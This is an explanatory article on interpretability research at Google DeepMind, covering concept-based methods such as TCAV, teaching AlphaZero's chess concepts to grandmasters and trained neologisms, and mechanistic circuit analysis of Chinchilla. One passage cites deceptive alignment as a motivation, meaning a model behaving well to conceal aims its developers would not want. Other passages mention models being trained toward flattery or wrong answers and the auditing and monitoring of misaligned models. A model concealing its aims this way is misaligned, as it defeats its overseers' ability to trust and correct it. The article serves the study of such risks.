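# Concept-based and mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind since 2023

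## How two interpretability groups came to share one laboratory

In machine learning, interpretability is the study of what a neural network has learned and how it produces its outputs. A network learns its rules through training, which adjusts its weights, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough. The result is a long chain of arithmetic that its builders cannot read the way they read a program.

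Google formed Google DeepMind in April 2023 by merging its Google Brain research team with the London laboratory DeepMind. The combined laboratory has two groups working on interpretability. Been Kim and close collaborators (the concept group) began at Google Brain and study how people and models can share concepts. The mechanistic interpretability team under Neel Nanda (the mechanistic team) is part of the laboratory's artificial general intelligence (AGI) safety organisation. The team set out to break language models down into their working parts and has since moved towards practical safety problems. The two groups disagree about whether a person should specify what to look for in a network or an algorithm should discover it, what evidence an explanation needs, and how far a model can help to explain itself.

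### Activations, directions, probes and features

A chess-playing network, for example, receives a position as numbers, and each of its layers turns the numbers from the layer before into new ones. The list of numbers that one layer computes for one position is an *activation*. Suppose that a layer computes only two numbers, and a researcher wants to know whether they indicate that the player to move has the bishop pair, meaning both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop. Two positions with the pair give the activations (3, 1) and (5, 4), and two without it give (1, 2) and (4, 6). Neither number alone separates the two groups, but the first minus the second does. The difference is 2 and 1 with the pair, and −1 and −2 without it. The weights in that subtraction, (1, −1), form a *direction*, an arrow in the space of possible activations along which the property varies. A *linear probe*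 is a rule of this kind that a computer fits to labelled examples. It multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold.

Real activations are far longer. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, computes 16,384 numbers at each of its 20 main layers. With that many numbers to combine, a probe can fit its training examples by chance. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) therefore penalised large weights so that each probe relied on only a small part of the activation. They also tested the probes on positions outside the training set.

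A probe that does better on a late layer than on the raw input shows that the network has rearranged the information so that a simple rule can extract it. The input already includes the bishops' positions, and no layer can add information about a position that the input lacked. McGrath and colleagues compare this to an image with scrambled pixels, which contains the same information as the original but is much harder for a person to interpret. A successful probe does not show that the network uses the information to choose a move, and the probe may have picked up some other property that usually accompanies the concept. Altering the activation and observing what changes would be a more direct test, though McGrath and colleagues warn that the alteration may push the network far outside its normal range and make its later computations incoherent.

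A *feature* is a property that researchers think the model represents internally, often as a direction. Chess players have the concept "bishop pair", but researchers have to investigate whether a given network has a matching feature.

One of two ways to begin is with a concept. AIhub's *#ICLR2022 invited talk round-up 2* (2022) describes how Kim explained this approach at a machine-learning conference. People collect images that show stripes, and the researcher finds the direction in the network's activations that represents "striped", then tests whether the network's prediction of "zebra" is sensitive to it. This is testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the method for which Kim is best known. Because the researcher chose the examples, they know roughly what the direction means, but they will find only concepts that somebody thought to look for.

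The other route starts with the network. An algorithm breaks the activations into recurring parts without any labels, and the researcher then tries to work out what each part represents. Mechanistic interpretability goes further and tries to recover the network's computation layer by layer. This route makes it easier to find something unexpected but harder to work out what the findings mean. McGrath and colleagues also tried a version of it on AlphaZero, using non-negative matrix factorisation, which rewrites activations as sums of a smaller set of patterns. Most of the patterns it found in the later layers remain unexplained.

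### Google Brain and DeepMind before 2023

Kim finished a doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2015, on interpretable models for collaboration between people and machines, and then joined Google. Google Research described her as a research scientist at Brain who built both methods for interpreting already-trained models and models that are interpretable from the start. On a personal page, Kim describes a broader aim of helping people communicate with complex models in "higher-level, human-friendly concepts" that make sense to everyone, whatever their knowledge of machine learning. The publications there include a good deal of criticism of the field's own tools. For example, a 2018 study showed that some saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a prediction, looked the same whether they came from a trained network or a random one.

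The two laboratories' interpretability researchers met well before the merger, through Tom McGrath's work at DeepMind on what AlphaZero had learned about chess. The 2021 preprint lists McGrath and Andrei Kapishnikov of Google Brain as lead authors who contributed equally. Their co-authors included Nenad Tomašev, Ulrich Paquet and chief executive Demis Hassabis from DeepMind, and Adam Pearce and Kim from Brain. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion, judged the play. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of TCAV, was added as an author when the study appeared in a journal in 2022.

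*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examined whether a network that had never seen a human game would learn to represent human chess concepts. It defined a concept as any function, specified in advance, that assigns a number to a position. The researchers took many concepts from the scoring formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, including material, mobility, king safety and threats, and wrote 116 more themselves. They then trained probes to read these concepts from the network, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, at every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's million training steps. Many concepts were hard to read from the raw input or the untrained network but became readable during training, often from about step 32,000. From step 64,000, a probe on the tenth layer accounted for more than three quarters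 of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. Accuracy on whether the opponent could give checkmate next move rose through the layers, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead. In all 12 of the extreme cases where the probe rated White's position above Stockfish's score, Black's queen was open to capture, usually in the middle of an exchange that Stockfish would have searched to its end. Some concepts, disproportionately those about pawns, remained hard to read throughout training. The probes measure only correlation, so the study is good evidence that human concepts can be read from AlphaZero's network but much weaker evidence that AlphaZero uses them to choose its moves.

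Lisa Schut's Oxford doctoral thesis, *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge* (2025), also records contact between the two laboratories. In the acknowledgements, she thanks Paquet and the "DEBL team" for hosting her at DeepMind, and separately thanks Kim and the "Deep Understanding team" at Google Brain. DeepMind also helped to fund the doctorate. Schut gives no dates for the two stays, but listing them separately suggests that Brain and DeepMind had not yet merged. She later led another AlphaZero study with McGrath, Kim and others, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, in which they taught chess grandmasters ideas drawn from the network. Among her Oxford mentors, Schut also names two people connected to the safety side of the laboratory, Lewis Smith, who later joined the mechanistic team, and Sebastian Farquhar, who now co-writes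 the public reports of that team's parent organisation.

### The merger and the move of 2024

Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told staff on 20 April 2023 that DeepMind and the Brain team would become "a single, focused unit" under his leadership. His stated reasons were speed, simpler decisions and the combination of talent with computing power. Zoubin Ghahramani would join the research leadership, reporting to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who would also lead a new scientific board with members from across the merged organisations. Pichai and Hassabis add in *Google DeepMind*, Google's own announcement, that Jeff Dean became chief scientist to both Google Research and the new laboratory. Google Research kept its work on responsible AI, under James Manyika.

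That last arrangement held for a year. In April 2024 Google's chief executive, Pichai, announced in *Building for our AI future* that the responsible AI teams in Google Research would move to Google DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". The announcement is not evidence that the concept group arrived this way, even though responsible AI and interpretability overlap. Pichai named no interpretability researcher or team, and Kim had worked at Brain, all of which had already moved in the 2023 merger. Some of Kim's co-authors may have been in Google Research outside Brain, and Pichai did not say whether any of them moved in 2024.

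None of these three notes mentions interpretability, and no public document sets out a plan to combine the two groups, divide the subject between them or keep them apart. Notes about a reorganisation of this size seldom mention small research teams, so the omission is not evidence of rivalry or of a deliberate plan to run two separate lines of research.

### The mechanistic team in the safety organisation

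The mechanistic team's position is much easier to trace, because its parent organisation publishes accounts of itself. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) describe mechanistic interpretability as a subteam of AGI Safety & Alignment, the laboratory's main team for technical work on existential risk from AI. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led that team, and DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg was its executive sponsor. The team belonged to a wider AI Safety and Alignment organisation under Dragan, which also included a group that trained the then-current Gemini models to be safe and another that worked on aligning models with a range of values and viewpoints.

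Interpretability was one of the team's three "big bets" at the time. The others were frontier safety, which tests whether models have dangerous capabilities, and amplified oversight, which aims to help people supervise systems more capable than they are. The subteam had begun with fairly small, precise questions. For a project called Tracr, researchers built networks that resembled language models but whose inner workings were known in advance, so that they could test interpretability tools on them. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that Tracr was less useful than they had hoped because the constructed networks differ so much from trained ones. In another project, researchers studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, gets from an answer to a multiple-choice question to the letter that labels it. By 2024 the subteam had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks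 that split activations into candidate features, and had publicly released a large set of them as Gemma Scope.

Nanda was working with McGrath by 2023, when the two coauthored *Copy Suppression*, a study of a single component of a language model. Arthur Conmy, another member of the team, lists the paper on a personal page. In 2024, Shah and colleagues named Nanda as one of their team's researchers and described the students he mentored as especially prolific, with more than ten interpretability papers. Nanda was running the mechanistic team when Rob Wiblin interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025.

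On Conmy's page, the team is the "Language Model Interpretability team", but Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) call themselves the "mechanistic interpretability team" in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The eight signatories of that statement announced a turn from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making AGI go well. They include Conmy and Smith but not McGrath.

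By July 2026 the parent organisation called itself the AGI Safety and Alignment Team. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, list Language Model Interpretability as one of its seven research areas and name Nanda as the lead. The team's remit now includes auditing models for misaligned behaviour, improving the systems that monitor them and speeding up other safety research.

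Kim's place in this structure is less clear. In December 2025 her page listed her as a senior staff research scientist at Google DeepMind but named no team or manager, and neither of the safety organisation's two summaries mentions her. In April 2026 she gave a workshop talk, *Better Together*, on the case for cooperation between people and AGI. The organisers used an old biography that still placed her at Google Brain. In August she gave a talk, *Changing Shapes*, on interpretability and the future of human agency at a mathematics institute's meeting on the foundations of interpretability.

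## The case for a shared language between people and models

The concept group's work assumes that people and models divide up the world differently. In a 2022 conference talk, Kim pictured this as two overlapping circles, one for what people know and one for what a machine knows. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) use the same picture in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that some concepts lie in only one circle, and they expect that even concepts that seem to lie in both will differ on close inspection. Their example of a machine-only concept comes from the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol. In the second game, AlphaGo surprised expert players with move 37 and went on to win, but nobody has yet worked out the general idea behind the move.

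If the premise is right, interpretability is a problem of communication. People need to make their own concepts clear to models, which gives them control, and to learn concepts from models, which gives them understanding. The group's chess research treats understanding as a goal in its own right. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) use an example from medicine in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, the preprint of the AlphaZero teaching study. A system that diagnoses cancer better than any doctor is useful, but doctors who learned the reasons behind its diagnoses could add their own skill and perhaps make new discoveries. Their larger aim is a world "where human agency and capability do not come second".

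Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that growth alone could bring models' concepts closer to human ones only while models are catching up with people. Language models have gone from barely coherent paragraphs to competent poetry and code, but a system that surpasses people can do things they don't yet know how to do, so people will have to learn more to keep up. This argument is good but limited, because some superhuman performance comes from sheer calculation rather than from concepts a person could learn. Schut and colleagues accept this and look only for new knowledge and new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge.

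### Testing a model for a human concept

The group's best-known method, TCAV, starts with a concept that a person already has. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced it for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They wanted a method that people with little machine-learning expertise could use, that worked on a trained network without retraining it, and that described a whole class of images instead of a single picture.

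To find out whether stripes matter when a network recognises zebras, a researcher collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one test, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine. The researcher runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. The classifier separates them with a flat boundary in the space of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

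For each picture of a zebra, the researcher then computes the network's gradient, which gives the rate at which the "zebra" score would change if each number in the activation increased slightly. Multiplying the gradient by the CAV, number by number, and adding up the results gives the directional derivative, the rate at which the score would change if the activation moved a little towards "striped". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which this derivative is positive.

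Suppose that the layer computes only two numbers, the CAV for "striped" is (0.6, 0.8), and there are five zebra pictures.

| Picture | Gradient | Directional derivative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 |
| 2 | (−1, 0.2) | −0.6 + 0.16 = −0.44 |
| 3 | (0.5, −0.1) | 0.3 − 0.08 = 0.22 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0 + 0.8 = 0.8 |
| 5 | (−0.5, −0.5) | −0.3 − 0.4 = −0.7 |

Three of the five derivatives are positive, so the score is 3/5, or 0.6. The score ignores the size of the derivatives, so picture 3 counts as much as picture 1 even though its derivative is less than a quarter as large. Kim and colleagues note that a researcher could use a measure that accounts for size.

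A classifier will find some boundary between any two sets of pictures, even random ones, so a CAV may mean nothing. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a different set of random pictures each time. They then test whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value at which moving towards the concept raises the class score for half of the pictures. A concept fails if its score swings between high and low and averages about 0.5. In one layer, for example, "dotted" got a high score for zebras but failed the test. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, describe the test as a comparison with the scores of random vectors. This baseline is safer because the scores of random directions in a particular layer may not average 0.5.

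The choice of random pictures also affects the CAV itself. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) showed mathematically that the variance of a CAV is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples, and they confirmed this on four kinds of data. Using four times as many examples would therefore halve the typical spread.

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV where they already had a good idea of the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. They then tested the networks on pictures without captions to see how much each had relied on the picture rather than the caption. TCAV scores for "picture" and "caption" closely followed these results. The researchers also showed 50 people saliency maps for two of the networks.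 People correctly identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

TCAV produced some expected results on two widely used image classifiers, such as the importance of red for fire engines. It also found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", although gender was not among the networks' training labels. Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. The model's grade 1 predictions were sensitive to a kind of aneurysm more typical of grade 2, and it often mistook grade 1 cases for grade 2. The doctor advising the researchers said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at grade 1, but TCAV, which had helped explain the error, gave her no way to do so.

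### Whose examples define the concept?

TCAV relies on a set of examples to define the concept they are meant to show. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023), found that the examples often fail to do so. (This Kim is Sunnie Kim of Princeton University, not Been Kim.) They computed CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene-classification network, once with each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. They compared the two CAVs for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly below zero for "rock".

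The classifiers had learned the concepts. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the CAVs averaged 92 on ADE20k and 88 on Pascal. Yet the two sets of CAVs pointed in almost unrelated directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the cause is what else the collections contain. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. The comparison shows that a label such as "rock" is not enough to identify a direction, but it does not show that every TCAV result would change, because two different CAVs could still produce similar TCAV scores. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using examples that resemble the model's training data.

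Ramaswamy and colleagues also raise a problem for concept-based explanations in general, which is that the concepts can be harder to recognise than the scene they are supposed to explain. When they trained simple classifiers on a standard network's activations, toilets, showers and bathtubs were all harder to recognise than bathrooms. Across the whole collection, the median accuracy score was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. The model therefore probably does not recognise these objects first and infer the bathroom from them, as an explanation of "bathroom" in terms of "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" suggests.

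The closest thing to a reply from the concept group's circle is a 2024 study by Nicolson and colleagues, whose second author, Lisa Schut, led the AlphaZero teaching study. They accept that CAVs can mislead and try to establish when. They built an artificial dataset, Elements, from shapes whose colour, texture and position they could control, so they knew which properties defined each class. One danger is entanglement, in which a CAV labelled "red", say, also responds to another property. In an example from Schut's thesis, when red shapes in the training data were more likely to be triangles, the score for "red" rose for the class "striped triangles", even though colour does not define that class. A CAV can also depend on position and represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general. Finally, a CAV from one layer may have no counterpart in another layer with the same effect on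 the output, so a result from a single layer may not hold for the whole model.

Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing CAVs in several layers, checking whether related concepts overlap as expected and mapping how a CAV varies across the image. When they applied this advice to an earlier study of skin cancer diagnosis, they found that entangled concepts had made the results impossible to interpret. Changing the set of negative examples could also change what a CAV meant. They still conclude that researchers should keep using CAVs, and they use one of the defects by building position-dependent CAVs to test whether a network treats a concept the same way wherever it appears. Their checks will catch some misleading results, but a TCAV score still depends on the examples chosen to illustrate the concept.

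### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

TCAV can detect only concepts that someone has thought to test for. The 2017 paper ended by suggesting that researchers might identify concepts automatically, and that concepts from networks that outperform people might help people improve. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut and colleagues put both suggestions into practice. They looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people did not, then tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

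"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that it helps with some task and that one player or program can pass it on to another, and "unit" means that it contains nothing superfluous. The paper also assumes that AlphaZero represents each concept as a direction in its activation space, and acknowledges that this will miss any concept with a more complicated form.

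AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network, which takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the result, and a search, which uses these outputs to explore possible continuations. The search selects one line of play over many inferior ones. Schut and colleagues reasoned that a concept might explain this choice. For example, if AlphaZero chose a line because it makes the pieces more active, then the values along some direction in the network's activations should be higher for positions in that line than for positions in the others.

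They therefore looked for a direction v for which v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step. Here z⁺ is the activation at one step of the preferred line, z⁻ is the activation at the same step of an inferior line, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Suppose that the preferred line gives the activations (2, 1) and (3, 1), and an inferior line gives (1, 1) and (1, 2). The direction (1, 0) qualifies, because it gives 2 and 3 for the first line against 1 and 1 for the second. Many directions will usually qualify, so the method picks the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most of the weights at zero. (The formula as published allows ties, which a direction consisting only of zeros would satisfy, so a working version needs some minimum gap.)

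For plans that aim to prevent something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They skipped pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also compared each preferred line with several inferior ones that branched off at different points, so that a direction would be less likely to mix several ideas.

Before searching for unknown concepts, Schut and colleagues tested a simpler form of the method on known ones. At the layer they mainly studied, the directions ranked new positions correctly 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the Stockfish chess engine. When they shifted AlphaZero's activations along the direction for a strategic theme, it solved more puzzles on that theme. This was better evidence that such directions can influence play than the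 2022 AlphaZero study, which had shown only that human concepts could be read from the network.

The search for new concepts started from positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger, selected different moves as best. The researchers applied two filters to the many candidate concepts this produced.

The first filter was teachability. The researchers used an earlier version of AlphaZero as the student, choosing one that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student to imitate the final version on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. If a concept is useful, the student should improve more from the concept's own positions than from random ones. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

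The second filter was novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network, and counted how many independent directions the activations covered. At the main layer the count was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human ones, although the human positions were slightly more varied as raw input. A concept passed if directions taken from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately than the same number taken from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived both filters. The test measures novelty against the games people have played, which don't fully reflect what people know, since a grandmaster might understand an idea but seldom get the chance to use it.

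Four grandmasters took part, all of whom had won a world championship title of some kind. The preprint's acknowledgements name them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved a set of puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and in the last round solved new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or last round. They did not tell the players what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

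| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

The study lists only the players' numbers beside the scores. (It gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 out of 16.) Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

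In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then brought it back. The pawn move weakened the black king, which let White sacrifice the queen several moves later for long-term advantage. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's bishop move "clever" and said an idea in another puzzle on the same concept was "not natural". This player solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards. With another concept, which involved gaining space while behind in material, a grandmaster found the right move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed the right move in a different puzzle afterwards.

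All four grandmasters improved, but it is unclear what they learned. Schut and colleagues compared the concept's positions with random ones when they taught the student network, but not when they taught the grandmasters. The players may have picked up a general habit of looking for slow, counterintuitive moves, which would help with any AlphaZero puzzle. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think such experienced players would be less prone to it. Differences in puzzle difficulty could also affect the results a great deal, since each round had only four puzzles per concept. They call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger study.

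They report that the average gain, 0.85 puzzles per concept, is statistically significant, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, all by whole puzzles, the standard error could not be below about 0.32. At that minimum, the average gain would still be more than two and a half standard errors above zero, but the real margin may be narrower. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that elite players can get better at predicting AlphaZero's choices by studying its play, and weaker evidence that they learned the specific concepts the method found.

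Schut and colleagues cannot say exactly what these concepts are. They describe the one behind the bishop puzzle as using tactical threats to achieve strategic and preventive aims, but admit that what its puzzles have in common may not be obvious. They suggest that a truly new concept may need a new word. In their study, they avoided the issue by relying on the players to generalise from examples.

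### New words for concepts that lack one

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose that people and models develop neologisms, or new words, for concepts that they do not share. They concede that a long enough description in ordinary English might capture any concept. But without the word "house", people would have to describe one every time they wanted to mention it, which would slow conversation, and they could not form words like "houseboat" or "courthouse".

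They also argue that words suit the purpose because they offer a useful level of detail. A word for the exact arrangement of chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to everything and so conveys very little. They see the same two dangers in interpretability. Behavioural tests alone are too coarse to show what a model will do next. A complete map of a network's circuits would be too fine, and they doubt that it would bring understanding even if researchers could finish it. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* and still do not meaningfully understand how it works. The comparison is a fair reason not to treat a map as an explanation, but it does not show that the map is useless, and even a partial one might answer a particular question.

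A new word may also keep researchers from reading their own expectations into a model. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single unit whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think an unfamiliar label would have reminded researchers that the unit's version of sentiment probably differs from the human one in ways nobody has yet examined.

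A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding. The researchers add one new token as a word for the concept and train only its embedding. They put the new word into ordinary requests, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ___ answer." Each request comes with one response that shows the concept and another that does not. Training adjusts the new embedding to make the first response more probable relative to the second. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

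In their first example, they asked Gemma, an openly available Google language model, to ensure that its answers had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000. On the test questions, the ordinary model's answers were never within these limits. When they replaced "ensure" with a new word they had trained, many more answers were. They trained another word to stand for diversity. When they repeatedly asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even after 100 guesses its chance of hitting a randomly chosen target was only about 20%. The new word made the guesses much more varied.

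Both of these words convey a human concept to the model. To make a word for one of the model's own concepts, the researchers had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the contrast between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. The word stands for what Gemma treats as a good answer. Gemma gave effusive answers when asked for an "extremely" good answer in this sense, and tended to refuse when asked for an "extremely not" good one, although the training had never included the negative form. The difference in Gemma's own scores was modest, at 3.8 against 3.2 out of 5.

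Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) followed with a more systematic test in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained words for seven simple concepts on a version of Gemma with four billion parameters, then measured how much of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples each new word closed. The model normally wrote 787 words, and the training examples for short answers averaged 90. The new word closed 105% of that gap, making the answers even shorter than the examples. Another language model rated answers for flattery and for wrongness from 1 to 10. Flattery scored 1.6 normally and 8.5 in the examples, wrongness scored 1.3 and 7.6, and the new words closed 103% of the gap for each. The word for long answers worked least well, closing only 36% of the gap between normal answers and examples about twice as long.

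They also tried five concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, including one related to islands and one covering forms of the word "write". AxBench scores each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it shows the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently, then combines the three scores. With the new words, answers scored between 1.54 and 1.91, compared with 0.4 or less without them. Answers to a prompt that described the concept in plain English scored between 1.72 and 1.92. So the new words worked well, but no better overall than describing the concept.

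A new word should be more valuable when a concept is hard to describe. In the experiments, the concept that came closest to this was "likely", meaning answers to which Gemini, a stronger model, would assign a higher probability than a reference answer. Gemma succeeded 67% of the time with a trained word and 28% of the time with five examples in the prompt. For short answers, the examples did better, with 92% against 74%. When a request combined "short", "likely" and a third word for using more numbers, the new words scored 0.48 overall and the examples 0.39.

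### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on single-sentence answers and asked Gemma for synonyms. One of its suggestions was "lack", which they took for a mistake. But when they asked for "a lack answer" to various questions, the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. A request for a tiramisu recipe produced "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The phrase also shortened the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms machine-only synonyms because they have a consistent effect on models but make little sense to people.

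Self-verbalization is a model's ability to describe a behaviour it has learned. Gemma could often do this, even though its training had included examples of the behaviour but no descriptions of it. When asked about the word it had learned for wrong answers, its description included "a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

A fluent description may be false, so Hewitt and colleagues devised a check called plug-in evaluation. They replace the new word in the request with the model's description of it and measure whether the behaviour still appears. This is straightforward for single-word synonyms. For longer descriptions, they asked Gemma 12 questions about the new word and had Gemini condense the answers into one instruction. The table shows how much of the gap between normal behaviour and the training examples each version closed.

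| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the new words, except for the description of frequent use of "like". The synonyms were much less reliable, and some may reflect the training procedure more than the concept. Each new word's embedding started as a copy of the embedding for "accurate" or "single". For the word that meant frequent use of "like", which started from "single", Gemma produced "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". For the word that meant short answers, which started from "accurate", it produced "exact",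 "precise", "accurate" and "identical". These synonyms look like remnants of the starting words.

The long descriptions may also have conveyed the concept through their style. When Gemma answers a question about the flattery word, that word is in the prompt, so the answer itself may be flattering. Gemini could then infer the concept from the tone, whatever Gemma wrote about it. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with "like", where Gemini may have picked up on how often the word appeared in Gemma's answers. A description that passes the test therefore works as an instruction, but it need not be a true account of what the model has learned, and "lack" shows that it need not even be intelligible to a person.

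*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a short summary of the neologism research, says nobody has yet established when models can describe what they have learned. It suggests they may do worse with concepts less closely tied to particular words. That would be a serious limitation, because the argument for neologisms was that the most important machine concepts have no plain English names, and all seven concepts in the table already have them.

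## The case for taking models apart into features and circuits

The mechanistic team's original case for taking models apart starts from the possibility that a model might deliberately mislead people, in which case asking it what it has learned would be unreliable. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) note that the usual methods for training and testing language models are based only on behaviour. These methods could miss deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well to conceal aims its developers would not want. Even if a deceptive model and a trustworthy one gave the same answers in every test, the computations behind those answers might differ.

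The team also hoped that following a model's reasoning would let people trace the cause of a false statement or a strange failure. People could then check whether the reasons a model gives are the ones it used, which would help with oversight methods such as debate, where models argue opposing sides and a person judges.

All of this depends on the computation having parts that people can understand. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to studies of image networks that began in 2017 and grew into the "Circuits" research programme in 2020. Its proponents described a network as a set of meaningful features connected by understandable algorithms. A *circuit* is a group of connected components that carry out one such algorithm. By 2023 researchers had described several circuits in small language models, including one that a 117-million-parameter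 version of GPT-2 uses to identify who receives something in a sentence.

Researchers disagreed about how complete an account of a model's computation needs to be. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that many people had hoped for "enumerative safety", which relies on an exhaustive and highly accurate account. The argument from deception supports that standard, since a hidden aim could be in any part left unexplained. Marks argued instead that if interpretability will ever be useful, a vague and approximate version should be useful already. Barez and colleagues still consider it unclear whether mechanistic methods can handle the failures that behavioural tests miss.

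### A circuit in Chinchilla

Most early circuits came from models far smaller than the ones that worried safety researchers. Lieberum and colleagues therefore tried the same techniques on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. They used multiple-choice questions from a standard benchmark, where the model must output the letter, A to D, of the right answer. This requires knowledge of the subject and the separate ability to match the right answer to its letter. Smaller versions of Chinchilla could not do the matching.

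| Parameters | Accuracy when choosing the letter | Accuracy when choosing the answer's text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the 7-billion-parameter model could identify some of the correct answers but could not turn them into letters. Lieberum and colleagues confirmed this with questions that required no knowledge, just picking the option that matched a given string of letters. Only the largest model did better than chance on these questions.

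Chinchilla is a transformer, the design behind most language models. Each of its 80 layers has 64 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the model computes its scores for the next token from the final total. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each component adds directly to the score for the correct letter. Averaged over 128 questions, 45 of the 5,200 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions.

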